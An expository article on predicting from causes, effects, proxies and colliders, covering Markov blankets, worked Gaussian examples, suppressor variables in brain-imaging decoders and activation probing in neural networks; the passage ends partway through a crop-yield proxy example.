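# Predicting from effects and proxies rather than causes

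## What are causes, effects, proxies and colliders?

Prediction means estimating the value of one variable, called the target and usually written *Y*, from the values of other variables. A good predictor of the target doesn't have to be one of its causes. For example, a barometer's reading drops before a storm, so it helps people forecast storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, and moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

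A barometer clearly predicts the weather without causing it, but it can be harder to tell whether a gene or a pattern of activity inside a neural network causes what it predicts. High accuracy doesn't show whether a predictor causes the target or only shares a cause with it. The most accurate predictor may not include any of the target's causes. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a child has measles learns more from the rash than from a list of the children who sat nearby, even though the infection caused the rash and probably came from one of those children.

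### Arrows and equations

Researchers make these distinctions precise with causal graphs, which have one node per variable and an arrow *A → B* wherever *A* is a direct cause of *B*. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). For example, adding tar in the lungs to a graph may replace an arrow from smoking to cancer with one arrow from smoking to tar and another from tar to cancer. The graph below adapts a lung-cancer example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018).

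```
smoking      →  lung cancer
genetics     →  lung cancer
lung cancer  →  coughing
lung cancer  →  fatigue
allergy      →  coughing
smoking      →  yellow fingers
```

Suppose the target is lung cancer. Smoking and genetics are its causes, or parents. They help determine the target, so changing them changes it. Coughing and fatigue are its effects, also called anticausal features. The target helps determine them, but changing them does not change the target. Cough syrup, for example, does not shrink tumours. Yellow fingers are a proxy. They can stand in for smoking when nobody recorded who smokes, though they neither cause lung cancer nor result from it.

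Coughing is also a collider, a common effect of two variables, here lung cancer and allergy. These two are independent in the graph. Among people who cough, though, each is informative about the other, because a cougher without an allergy must have some other reason to cough, and cancer is one. All of these roles depend on the target, so lung cancer would be a cause if the target were fatigue.

The graph leaves open how strongly a parent acts and in what form. Structural equations fill that in. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, every variable gets an assignment

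$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for noise, meaning whatever else bears on $X_i$ from outside the model. The sign := marks a one-way relation. The right side sets the left side, and nobody may rearrange the equation, as they could in ordinary algebra, to make an effect set its cause. For the barometer there are two equations of interest: the reading is a function of pressure and noise, and the storm is a function of pressure and some other noise. The reading does not appear in the equation for the storm.

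An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. This means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and, in the graph, deleting the arrows that point into the variable. *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the knob at 3, the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone overrides the burner and holds the flame at 1, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3, because an intervention can affect only variables that lie further along the arrows. Someone who merely saw a low flame could reasonably infer that the knob had been turned down, but the person who forced the flame low could not.

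Not every deliberate change counts as an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two counterexamples. In the first, an experimenter watches the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer needle to match. The needle and the storm stay correlated, although the needle does not cause the storm. Setting the needle with a randomising device solves this problem. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Randomising alone would not solve this problem, because giving the drug affects recovery by a route other than the drug itself. A proper intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that any change in the target comes about only through the variable that the experimenter set.

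### Why the best predictor uses the Markov blanket

Causal graphs come with an assumption, the causal Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into one factor per variable. Write *S* for smoking, *G* for genetics, *A* for allergy, *C* for coughing, *F* for fatigue and *N* for yellow fingers, with *Y* as lung cancer:

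$$P(S,G,A,Y,C,F,N) = P(S)\,P(G)\,P(A)\,P(Y\mid S,G)\,P(C\mid Y,A)\,P(F\mid Y)\,P(N\mid S)$$

To predict *Y* for a particular patient, hold the other six variables at the values the patient has, and compare the product under "cancer" with the product under "no cancer". Every factor without a *Y* in it is the same both times and cancels. What remains is

$$P(Y\mid S,G,A,C,F,N) \;\propto\; P(Y\mid S,G)\,P(C\mid Y,A)\,P(F\mid Y)$$

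The variables that remain alongside *Y* are smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy. They make up the Markov blanket of the target: its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Yellow fingers are excluded because they add no information once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. Allergy has no influence on cancer, but it is included because the doctor needs it to judge how strongly a cough suggests cancer. A predictor that uses only causes keeps the factor $P(Y\mid S,G)$ and discards the other two, which contain the evidence from the disease's effects.

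Yu and colleagues prove more generally that no set of features carries more information about the target than its Markov blanket, where information means how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the target. The blanket is also the smallest set that makes all remaining variables irrelevant. Janzing (2014), in *Inferring causality from passive observations*, explains that the blanket must include the target's parents and children because no other variables can screen the target off from them. Knowing the children's values then opens a connection between the target and the children's other parents, so the blanket must include those parents too.

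Ordinary feature selection seeks the same set, even though it picks variables for their relevance to the target, regardless of causation. Accuracy alone is therefore no reason to prefer causes to effects.

The result depends on assumptions that Yu and colleagues state explicitly. One is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none comes from two influences that happen to offset each other. Another is causal sufficiency, which requires that the data include any common cause of two variables. Real datasets often violate this second assumption. If the hospital never asked about smoking, the factor that linked yellow fingers to smoking no longer cancels, and yellow fingers become useful for predicting cancer. Proxies are useful in a predictor mostly because they carry information about variables that nobody measured. The number of samples needed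 to find the blanket can also grow exponentially with the number of features already selected, so practical methods approximate it.

### Three questions about the same two variables

It is easy to run together three questions about a variable *X* and a target *Y*:

- What value will *Y* have, given that *X* has the value *x*?
- What value would *Y* have if someone set *X* to *x* by hand?
- What mechanism sets *Y*?

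Statisticians write the probability of *Y* when *X* is observed to equal *x* as $P(Y \mid X=x)$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of *Y* when *X* is set to *x* by hand. The mechanism is the structural equation for *Y*, which specifies *Y*'s parents and the function that relates them to *Y*.

An example with invented numbers shows how much prediction and intervention can differ. Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, and a storm follows on 70% of those days and on 10% of the others. The barometer reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and, by error, on 10% of the rest. A forecaster who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at about 52%, because the reading raises the probability of low pressure from 20% to about 69%. If somebody has forced the needle to "low", the probability of low pressure stays at 20%, and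 the chance of a storm is 22%, the same as on any other day. Both storm figures are averages of 70% and 10%, weighted by the probability that pressure is low or not.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity correlates equally well with a trait, so either gene is equally useful for predicting it. But one gene causes the trait, while the other only shares a cause with it. Knocking out the first gene therefore lowers the trait, while knocking out the second has no effect on it. Identifying the causal gene requires an experiment or some prior knowledge of the biology, because the correlations alone don't distinguish the two.

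For many purposes, a prediction is enough. Janzing gives the example of a health insurer that asks customers about their age, job, hobbies and address. The insurer doesn't need to know whether a hobby causes illness or is only correlated with it, as long as the hobby predicts the risk. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) notes that the number of storks might help predict a region's birth rate, but that politicians couldn't raise the birth rate by adding storks.

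They also note that machine learning often infers a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. For example, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention guides the hand that produces the image. A program that reads the digit from the image works backwards along the arrows, which is a reasonable way to do the task.

Identifying a mechanism takes more than a successful intervention. In the lung-cancer graph, getting people to stop smoking would change how many of them cough, but smoking does not appear in the equation for coughing because it affects coughing only through cancer. An experimenter who measured only smoking and coughing would correctly report a causal effect but could still be quite wrong about what directly causes coughing.

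Knowing the mechanism also lets us answer questions about single cases. In an example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, *Y* := 3*X* + noise, and someone has observed *X* = 2 and *Y* = 6.5. The noise in this case must have been 0.5, so if *X* had been 1, *Y* would have been 3.5. In a new case, an experimenter who sets *X* to 1 can predict only that *Y* will be around 3.

### The same distinctions inside a neural network

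A neural network is an unusually convenient causal system because anyone who has its parameters can read every equation and set any variable. The network computes in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) represents this computation as a chain of assignments from input to output, $\mathbf{a}^{(l)} := f^{(l)}(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)})$. A layer's activations are the numbers $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ that the network computes there for a given input. A language model has a separate set of activations at each position in the text.

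Most language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector and then refine it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each layer's contribution into the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

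*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools for studying activations into observational and interventional ones. The main observational tool here is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable at that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

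Steering is an intervention that adds a direction to a model's activations to change what the model does. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks it into three steps: choosing a concept, computing its direction (often by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set), and adding that direction at chosen layers while the model runs. The model's parameters stay fixed, and a scaling factor controls how much of the direction is added, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains.

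Ablation removes a component's contribution to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists two common versions, which replace the component's activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Activation patching is more selective and replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the activation carries information about the landmark and not, say, the language of the sentence.

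Joshi and colleagues show how the barometer problem recurs in a model's refusal of harmful requests. Suppose a probe uses one layer's activations to predict, with high accuracy, whether the model will refuse. Those activations may cause the refusal. It is equally possible that earlier layers encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal, so that the activations, like a barometer's needle, predict the outcome without causing it. To tell which is true, someone has to change the activations and observe what the model does.

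## When does an effect predict better than a cause?

The best predictor normally uses the target's whole Markov blanket, causes and effects together. How much each of them contributes depends on where the noise enters. A chain *C → Y → E*, with the target in the middle, is enough to work this out:

$$Y = C + N_1, \qquad E = Y + N_2$$

Here *C* is a cause of the target and *E* is an effect of it. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, and the two noise terms are independent of *C* and of each other. *C* and *N*₁ have variance 1, and *N*₂ has variance 0.25. The target's variance is therefore 2, half of it from *C* and half from *N*₁.

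The best prediction of *Y* from *C* alone is *C* itself. The error is then *N*₁, which has variance 1, so the cause explains 50% of the target's variance. The best prediction from *E* alone is *E* multiplied by Var(*Y*)/Var(*E*) = 2/2.25, or about 0.89, because part of the variation in *E* is noise. This leaves an error variance of 0.22, so the effect explains 89% of the target's variance.

To use both, start from the causal guess *C* and correct it. The difference *E − C* equals *N*₁ + *N*₂, which is the missing part of *Y* blurred by some measurement noise. *N*₁ accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance of that difference, so the best estimate of *N*₁ is 0.8(*E − C*), and

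$$\hat Y = C + 0.8\,(E - C) = 0.2\,C + 0.8\,E$$

| Known variables | Best prediction of *Y* | Mean squared error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | *C* | 1.00 | 50% |
| *E* | 0.89*E* | 0.22 | 89% |
| *C* and *E* | 0.2*C* + 0.8*E* | 0.20 | 90% |

Once the model has the effect, adding the cause gains it about one percentage point.

Raising *C* by one unit raises *Y* by one unit, but the regression gives *C* a weight of only 0.2 because it compares cases that have the same *E*. Among those cases, one with a higher *C* tends to have a lower *N*₁, and the two mostly cancel. Setting *E* by hand doesn't change *Y*, but it changes the forecast by 0.8 per unit. As *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) points out, any effect of the target that a model takes as input becomes a cause of the model's prediction.

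*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same chain with variance σ² for *C* and *N*₁ and variance 1 for *N*₂. The weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. A σ² of 4 gives 0.2 and 0.8 again. At a σ² of 20, the cause's weight drops to about 0.05, although its causal influence is still 1.

### The break-even point

Let *V* be the target's variance, *r* the share of it that the cause explains, and *v* the variance of the noise in the effect. The effect explains *V*/(*V + v*), so it beats the cause when

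$$\frac{V}{V+v} > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v < V\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

In the example *V* is 2 and *r* is 0.5, so the effect wins as long as its noise variance is below 2. That is eight times the noise it actually has. If the cause explained only 10%, the effect could carry noise with nine times the target's variance and still draw level. If the cause explained 99%, the noise would have to stay below about 1% of the target's variance. (When the effect responds to the target with some strength *b* other than 1, divide its noise variance by *b*² first.)

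This formula gives effects no inherent advantage over causes. For a single linear-Gaussian pair, the share of variance explained is the squared correlation, which is the same in both directions, so *C* and *Y* each explain 50% of the other's variance. Whether a cause or an effect of *Y* predicts it better therefore depends on which is more strongly correlated with *Y*.

People are generally more confident when they reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes research in which participants thought they could predict a son's height from his father's more accurately than a father's from his son's.

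### Why the link to the effect is often tighter

An effect reflects all the target's causes, including unmeasured ones. In the chain, *C* contains no information about *N*₁, while *E* contains all of *N*₁, plus a little noise.

An effect is more likely to predict better than any single cause when the target has many causes. If *k* independent causes contribute equally, each explains at most 1/*k* of the target's variance, and less if there is also noise. By the break-even formula, an effect beats each cause as long as its noise variance is below *k* − 1 times the target's variance. If the causes are correlated, each can explain more than 1/*k* because it also carries information about the others.

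A strong cause can be a weak predictor. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) considers a marker that triples the odds of a disease, which epidemiologists would regard as a large association. Suppose 10% of healthy people have the marker, so their odds of having it are 1 to 9. The odds among the sick are three times that, or 1 to 3, so the marker identifies only 25% of them.

Combining many causes improves prediction, but often by less than one might hope. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of DNA variants that correlate with a disease. Some of these variants only sit near a causal one on the chromosome, but none is an effect of the disease. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) examined 926 such scores for 310 diseases. At a cut-off where 5% of the people who stayed healthy tested positive,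 the median score identified 11% of those who fell ill. In one dataset, adding genetic scores to the conventional risk factors for heart disease and stroke raised the detection rate from 60% to 61% and lowered the false positive rate from 24% to 23%.

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. According to *The diagnostic accuracy of cardiac ultrasound for acute myocardial ischemia*, a high-sensitivity troponin test at admission to an emergency department has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 78%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for genetic scores, because genetic scores forecast illness years ahead and troponin detects damage that has already happened. Risk factors in emergency patients are a closer comparison. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 5,773 such patients with symptoms that suggested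 heart trouble. Among the 1,743 without clinically obvious coronary disease, the only traditional risk factors that mattered in men were a family history of heart attacks and diabetes, which raised the risk by a factor of 2.4.

An effect can also predict better than a cause when noise builds up along a causal chain. Suppose each variable equals the one before it plus fresh noise of variance 1, and the first has variance 1. The third variable then has variance 3. The second explains 67% of that variance and the fourth explains 75%, because the same amount of new noise is a smaller share of the fourth variable's larger variance. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes this pattern in simulated data and uses it to recover the order of the variables. The pattern doesn't always hold. If each variable is *half* the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the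 variance settles at 4/3, and a variable's direct cause and direct effect then predict it equally well, each explaining 25% of its variance.

Finally, a target can have several effects, and averaging them reduces the noise. The original target has variance 2, so one effect with a noise variance of 2 explains 50% of the target's variance, which is the break-even point. The average of four such effects has a noise variance of 0.5, so it explains 2/2.5 = 80%, and the average of sixteen explains 94%. Measuring *C* four times wouldn't improve the prediction, because the measurement of *C* was already exact and the remaining error comes from *N*₁.

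Averaging works only to the extent that the effects' errors are independent. If half of each effect's noise variance comes from a shared source, four effects explain 62%, and adding more cannot raise this above 67%. For example, four thermometers on the same sunny wall share the error caused by the sun's heat.

### When causes win

Causes predict better than effects when the mechanism that sets the target is nearly deterministic. On a gas grill, for example, the controls predict the flame better than the meat does, because they set the flame almost exactly, while the state of the meat also depends on its thickness and how long it has been cooking. Someone who knew every cause and the exact mechanism would not need effects to predict the target.

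Causes also predict better when the effects are noisy enough. An electrocardiogram records an effect of a heart attack, but *The diagnostic accuracy of cardiac ultrasound* reports that its sensitivity is only 29–45%, so it misses more than half of the cases. Heart attacks raise troponin, but so do heart failure and chronic kidney disease, which add noise when a doctor doesn't know about them.

An effect may also lose information that averaging cannot recover. If *E = Y*², and *Y* is as likely to be positive as negative, *E* gives the size of *Y* but not its sign. Then *Y* explains all the variance in *E*, but the best guess of *Y* from *E* is always zero.

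The most common reason to rely on causes is that the effects haven't happened yet. Doctors often repeat the troponin test after one to three hours, because blood drawn too soon after chest pain starts can give a false negative. Ten years before a heart attack, there is no troponin from it to measure, so a forecaster has to rely on blood pressure, smoking and genes. Even the best predictor in a dataset is useless for forecasting if its value isn't known until after the target's.

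### The shape of a backward regression

The two directions predict equally well when the variables are Gaussian and linearly related, but this can change under other conditions. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a target *Y* and a noise term are both uniformly distributed, and the effect is their sum. The regression from cause to effect is a straight line, but they describe the regression from effect to cause as "rather complex".

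Suppose *Y* lies between 0 and 4 and the noise between −1 and 1. A reading of *E* = 2 leaves *Y* anywhere from 1 to 3, so the best guess is 2. A reading of 4.5 would put *Y* between 3.5 and 5.5, but *Y* can't exceed 4, so the best guess is the midpoint of 3.5 and 4, which is 3.75. Working through all the readings gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E=e] = \begin{cases} (e+1)/2 & -1 \le e \le 1 \\ e & \;\;\,1 \le e \le 3 \\ (e+3)/2 & \;\;\,3 \le e \le 5 \end{cases}$$

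The bends come from the bounds of *Y*'s distribution, not from the mechanism, which is just addition. They disappear when the target and the noise have ranges of equal width. *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu, 2016) gives an example with a cause between 0 and 1 and noise between −0.5 and 0.5, where the backward regression on the effect *E* is the straight line *E*/2 + 0.25.

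*A Backwards View for Assessment* (2013) recommends building probabilistic models for diagnosis in the causal direction first and then reversing them, because models that are simple in that direction are often much more complex in the direction doctors use.

A more complicated regression isn't necessarily less accurate. In the example with the range from 0 to 4, *Y* explains 80% of the variance in *E*, and *E* explains 81% of the variance in *Y*. A straight line would explain 80% in either direction. The forward regression, which predicts *E* from *Y*, is a straight line, so it can't do better than that. The backward regression is curved, so it explains slightly more.

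### Error asymmetry in nonlinear pairs

Blöbaum and two groups of co-authors have argued that prediction errors are nevertheless smaller in the causal direction, under certain conditions. Suppose that *E* = φ(*C*) + *N*, where φ is an increasing function that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself, and that the noise is small and equally large everywhere. The error in predicting *E* from *C* is then Var(*N*). The error in predicting *C* from *E* is approximately

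$$\mathrm{Var}(N)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\varphi'(C)^2}\right]$$

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, explain this by picturing the scatter plot as a thick line. The vertical width of the line is the uncertainty about the effect, and the horizontal width is the uncertainty about the cause. Where the line is flat, the horizontal width is much the larger.

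Flat stretches of φ increase the backward error more than steep stretches reduce it. Suppose φ has a slope of 0.5 over the first half of its range and 1.5 over the second, with the data spread evenly. The backward error is then 4 times the forward error in the first half and 0.44 times in the second, which averages to 2.2 times.

This argument holds only if the data aren't concentrated where φ is steep. If 90% of the cases fell in the steep half, the ratio would drop to 0.8 and the effect would predict the cause with the smaller error. The papers rule this out with an independence postulate, which in the simplest case requires the slope of φ to be uncorrelated with the density of the cause, on the grounds that a law of nature doesn't adjust to its inputs. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the postulate can fail if someone designed the mechanism for its inputs, or if the mechanism adapted to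 them over a long time.

Both papers also assume that the two variables have no common cause, but they compare different predictors. The 2016 theorem compares φ with its exact inverse, which is usually not the best guess. In the equal-width example above, guessing *C = E* gives twice the mean squared error of the line *E*/2 + 0.25. The 2019 theorem compares the best least-squares predictions in both directions and allows the noise to depend on the cause. It proves that, as the noise shrinks towards zero, the ratio of backward to forward error approaches a limit of at least 1, with equality only if φ is linear. It doesn't establish how small the noise has to be.

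The result also depends on measuring both variables on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the uniform example with the range from 0 to 4 this way gives an error of 0.009 for predicting the effect and 0.016 for predicting the cause. These errors make the causal direction look clearly better, even though the effect explains a slightly larger share of the cause's variance than the cause explains of the effect's. In the two-slope example, the causal direction is better on both rescaled error and share of variance explained.

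In the 2016 paper's test on real data, the error was smaller in the causal direction for 88 of 92 pairs of variables. But Blöbaum and colleagues fitted a curve in the causal direction and inverted it to predict causes from effects, instead of fitting a second curve for that direction. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well effects can predict causes.

The 2019 paper's method was to fit both directions separately and guess that the one with the smaller error was causal. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran this method on 102 real pairs with known directions and found a weighted accuracy of 70.7%, where chance would give 50%. Choosing the type of curve in advance, instead of reporting the type that did best, lowered this to about 63–65%. With a highly flexible regression, the method fitted both directions equally well and did no better than chance.

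Blöbaum and colleagues likewise found that a simple curve, *ax*² + *c*, worked best on real data, although it was unlikely to be the true relationship. They suggest that a simple function may do well at predicting an effect from its cause, while the reverse direction needs a more complex function. If so, much of the asymmetry in real data depends on how simple the regression is, and someone with enough data to fit a flexible model may lose little accuracy by predicting a cause from its effect.

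## How do colliders and proxies improve a prediction?

A variable can improve a prediction without influencing the target, as allergy does in the lung-cancer graph. The improvement can be large. Suppose

$$S = Y + U$$

where the target *Y* has variance 1 and *U* is independent of *Y*, with variance 9. *S* is a collider, because *Y* and *U* both help determine it. For example, people who want to weigh a restless cat often step on the scales with the cat in their arms. The reading *S* is then the cat's weight *Y* plus the person's weight *U*, with all three counted as deviations from their averages.

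The reading *S* has a variance of 10, and only 1 of that comes from the cat, so *S* explains 10% of the variation in cats' weights. The person's weight explains none of it, assuming heavy people don't keep heavier cats. But subtracting the person's weight from *S* gives the cat's weight exactly.

| Known variables | Best prediction of *Y* | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | 0.1*S* | 10% |
| *U* | 0 | 0% |
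| *S* and *U* | *S* − *U* | 100% |

The regression weight of −1 on *U* comes from comparing cases with the same *S*. Among people whose scales show 80 kg, the heavier ones must be holding the lighter cats. Across all people there is no such relationship, and losing weight wouldn't change how much a person's cat weighs. A large regression weight therefore doesn't prove that a variable causes the target, or even that the two are correlated.

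*Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) credits P. Horst with noticing such variables in 1941. He named them suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variation in the other predictors. An inexact suppressor can still be useful. If people guess their own weight with an error variance of 1, the guess and the reading together explain about 53% of the variation in the cats' weights.

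Weights can mislead in other ways. Suppose *U* is unavailable, but there is a second measurement *T* = *Y*/2 + *U*. Then *Y* = 2*S* − 2*T*, so *T* gets a negative weight although it tends to rise with *Y*. In a chain *Y → A → B*, a good predictor that already uses *A* gives *B* no weight, even though *B* is an effect of *Y*.

### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists often train a decoder, a model that predicts what a person is seeing or doing from many channels of brain data, such as the electrodes of an electroencephalogram (EEG). The decoder's weights can be misleading as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong places and miss the right ones.

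Their simplest example has the same structure as the cat on the scales. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best weights are 1 and −1, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. Similarly, a decoder that detects whether a stimulus has just appeared may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it, and so give a large weight to a period when the brain had not yet responded to the stimulus.

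Haufe and colleagues also construct a case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Channel 2 is negatively correlated with the noise in channel 1, so adding it cancels some of that noise. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, which raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The weight on channel 2 is this large partly because channel 2 varies much less. If both channels had the same spread, its weight would be a little under half that of channel 1, which is still far from zero.

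Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish between a filter and a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels. A pattern gives the strength and sign with which the signal shows up in each channel. With the channels in a vector *x*, the filters in a matrix *W* and the patterns in a matrix *A*, the two models are

$$\hat s = W^\top x, \qquad x = A\hat s + \varepsilon$$

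where $\hat s$ is the extracted signal and ε is whatever else the channels contain. If ε is uncorrelated with $\hat s$, the covariance between the channels and the signal equals $A\Sigma_{\hat s}$. The filter equation gives the same covariance as $\Sigma_x W$, so

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the extracted signals. With a single signal, each entry of the pattern is just the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the output's variance. For *S* and *U*, the output has variance 1, and the formula gives

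$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern correctly shows that *S* contains the target and *U* does not. The example with the doubled weight also gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout, compared with 0.44 for the weights of an ordinary logistic regression. Penalising large weights raised the weights' correlation to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero raised it to 0.65. Even then, the weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained no signal, so a simpler set of weights does not necessarily show more accurately where the signal is.

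They also analysed a five-minute EEG of a man resting with his eyes closed in a car, and extracted five rhythms. A single electrical source inside the head could reproduce each pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best correlations for the filters were between 0.27 and 0.56. Nobody knew the true sources, but the patterns at least looked like something a brain could produce.

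For ordinary least-squares decoders with a single target, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which a researcher could calculate without training a decoder. The formula is more useful for other kinds of decoder and when the signal isn't known in advance. It can't separate two brain processes that tend to occur together, and a decoder that extracts the signal badly will produce a bad pattern.

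Researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it before comparing brain regions, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies it to language-model probes.

### What does it mean for a variable to be important?

The same problem affects tools that score how much each input matters to a machine-learning model. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), various popular tools systematically give suppressors a non-zero score. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on the model's output from its statistical relationship with the target. In the cat example, the person's weight influences the output but has no statistical relationship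 with the cat's weight. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs should be told about the person's weight, since removing it would cut the explained share from 100% to 10%, but a non-zero score would mislead a scientist looking for things that go along with a cat's weight.

Scoring each variable by itself avoids giving credit to suppressors, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that this isn't sufficient either. A staircase light with a switch on each floor shows one reason. Flipping either switch changes the light, but if each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. Scoring each switch by itself would therefore miss both causes.

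### Causal and anticausal brain decoders

Whether a brain decoder predicts in the causal or the anticausal direction depends on the experiment. In *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2014) start from the fact that a stimulus affects the brain, which then produces a response. A decoder that uses brain activity to predict which ear a sound was played in is anticausal, because it infers a cause from its effects. If it instead predicts which hand a person is about to move, it works in the causal direction.

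A causal decoder may still rely on channels that don't cause the response. Suppose hidden brain activity *H* triggers a movement and also affects channel 1, while channel 2 affects channel 1 but not the movement:

```
channel 2  →  channel 1  ←  H  →  movement
```

The decoder uses channel 1 as a proxy for *H*, and channel 2 to remove some of the noise from channel 1. Neither channel causes the movement.

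*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows that two tests together can reveal more than either does alone. The first is whether a channel on its own varies with the stimulus or response. The second is whether adding the channel improves a decoder that already has all the other channels.

| Varies with the condition by itself | Improves the decoder | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
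|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Channels that provide context are suppressors. The conclusions are firmer for stimuli than for responses because an experimenter can randomize stimuli but not responses. Randomization rules out a common cause of the stimulus and the brain activity. The rules also assume faithfulness, so they would fail for anything wired like the staircase light.

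Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 men given on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan an arm movement. They measured the strength of one rhythm in six brain sources. It varied with the instruction in all six, but only two sources improved the decoder, one in the sensorimotor cortex and one in the visual cortex. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly.

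That conclusion depends on not finding an improvement, which is weaker evidence than finding one. A source counted as irrelevant if its p-value across subjects was above 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126, so more data could easily change its classification. The label "indirect" also applies only relative to the six sources in the analysis.

### A proxy for a cause that nobody measured

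A proxy can stand in for a missing cause, as yellow fingers do for smoking. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a small model in which this helps under some conditions and does harm under others. The target is the sum of two causes and some noise:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$$

The proxy *X* rises with the first cause and falls with the second, and it has noise of its own:

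$$X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody can observe *C*₁. Suppose, for example, that *Y* is a field's crop yield, *C*₁ is the fertility of its soil and *C*₂ is the rainfall. *X* is the reading from a cheap fertility sensor, which is too low when the ground is wet. The reading does not affect the crop.

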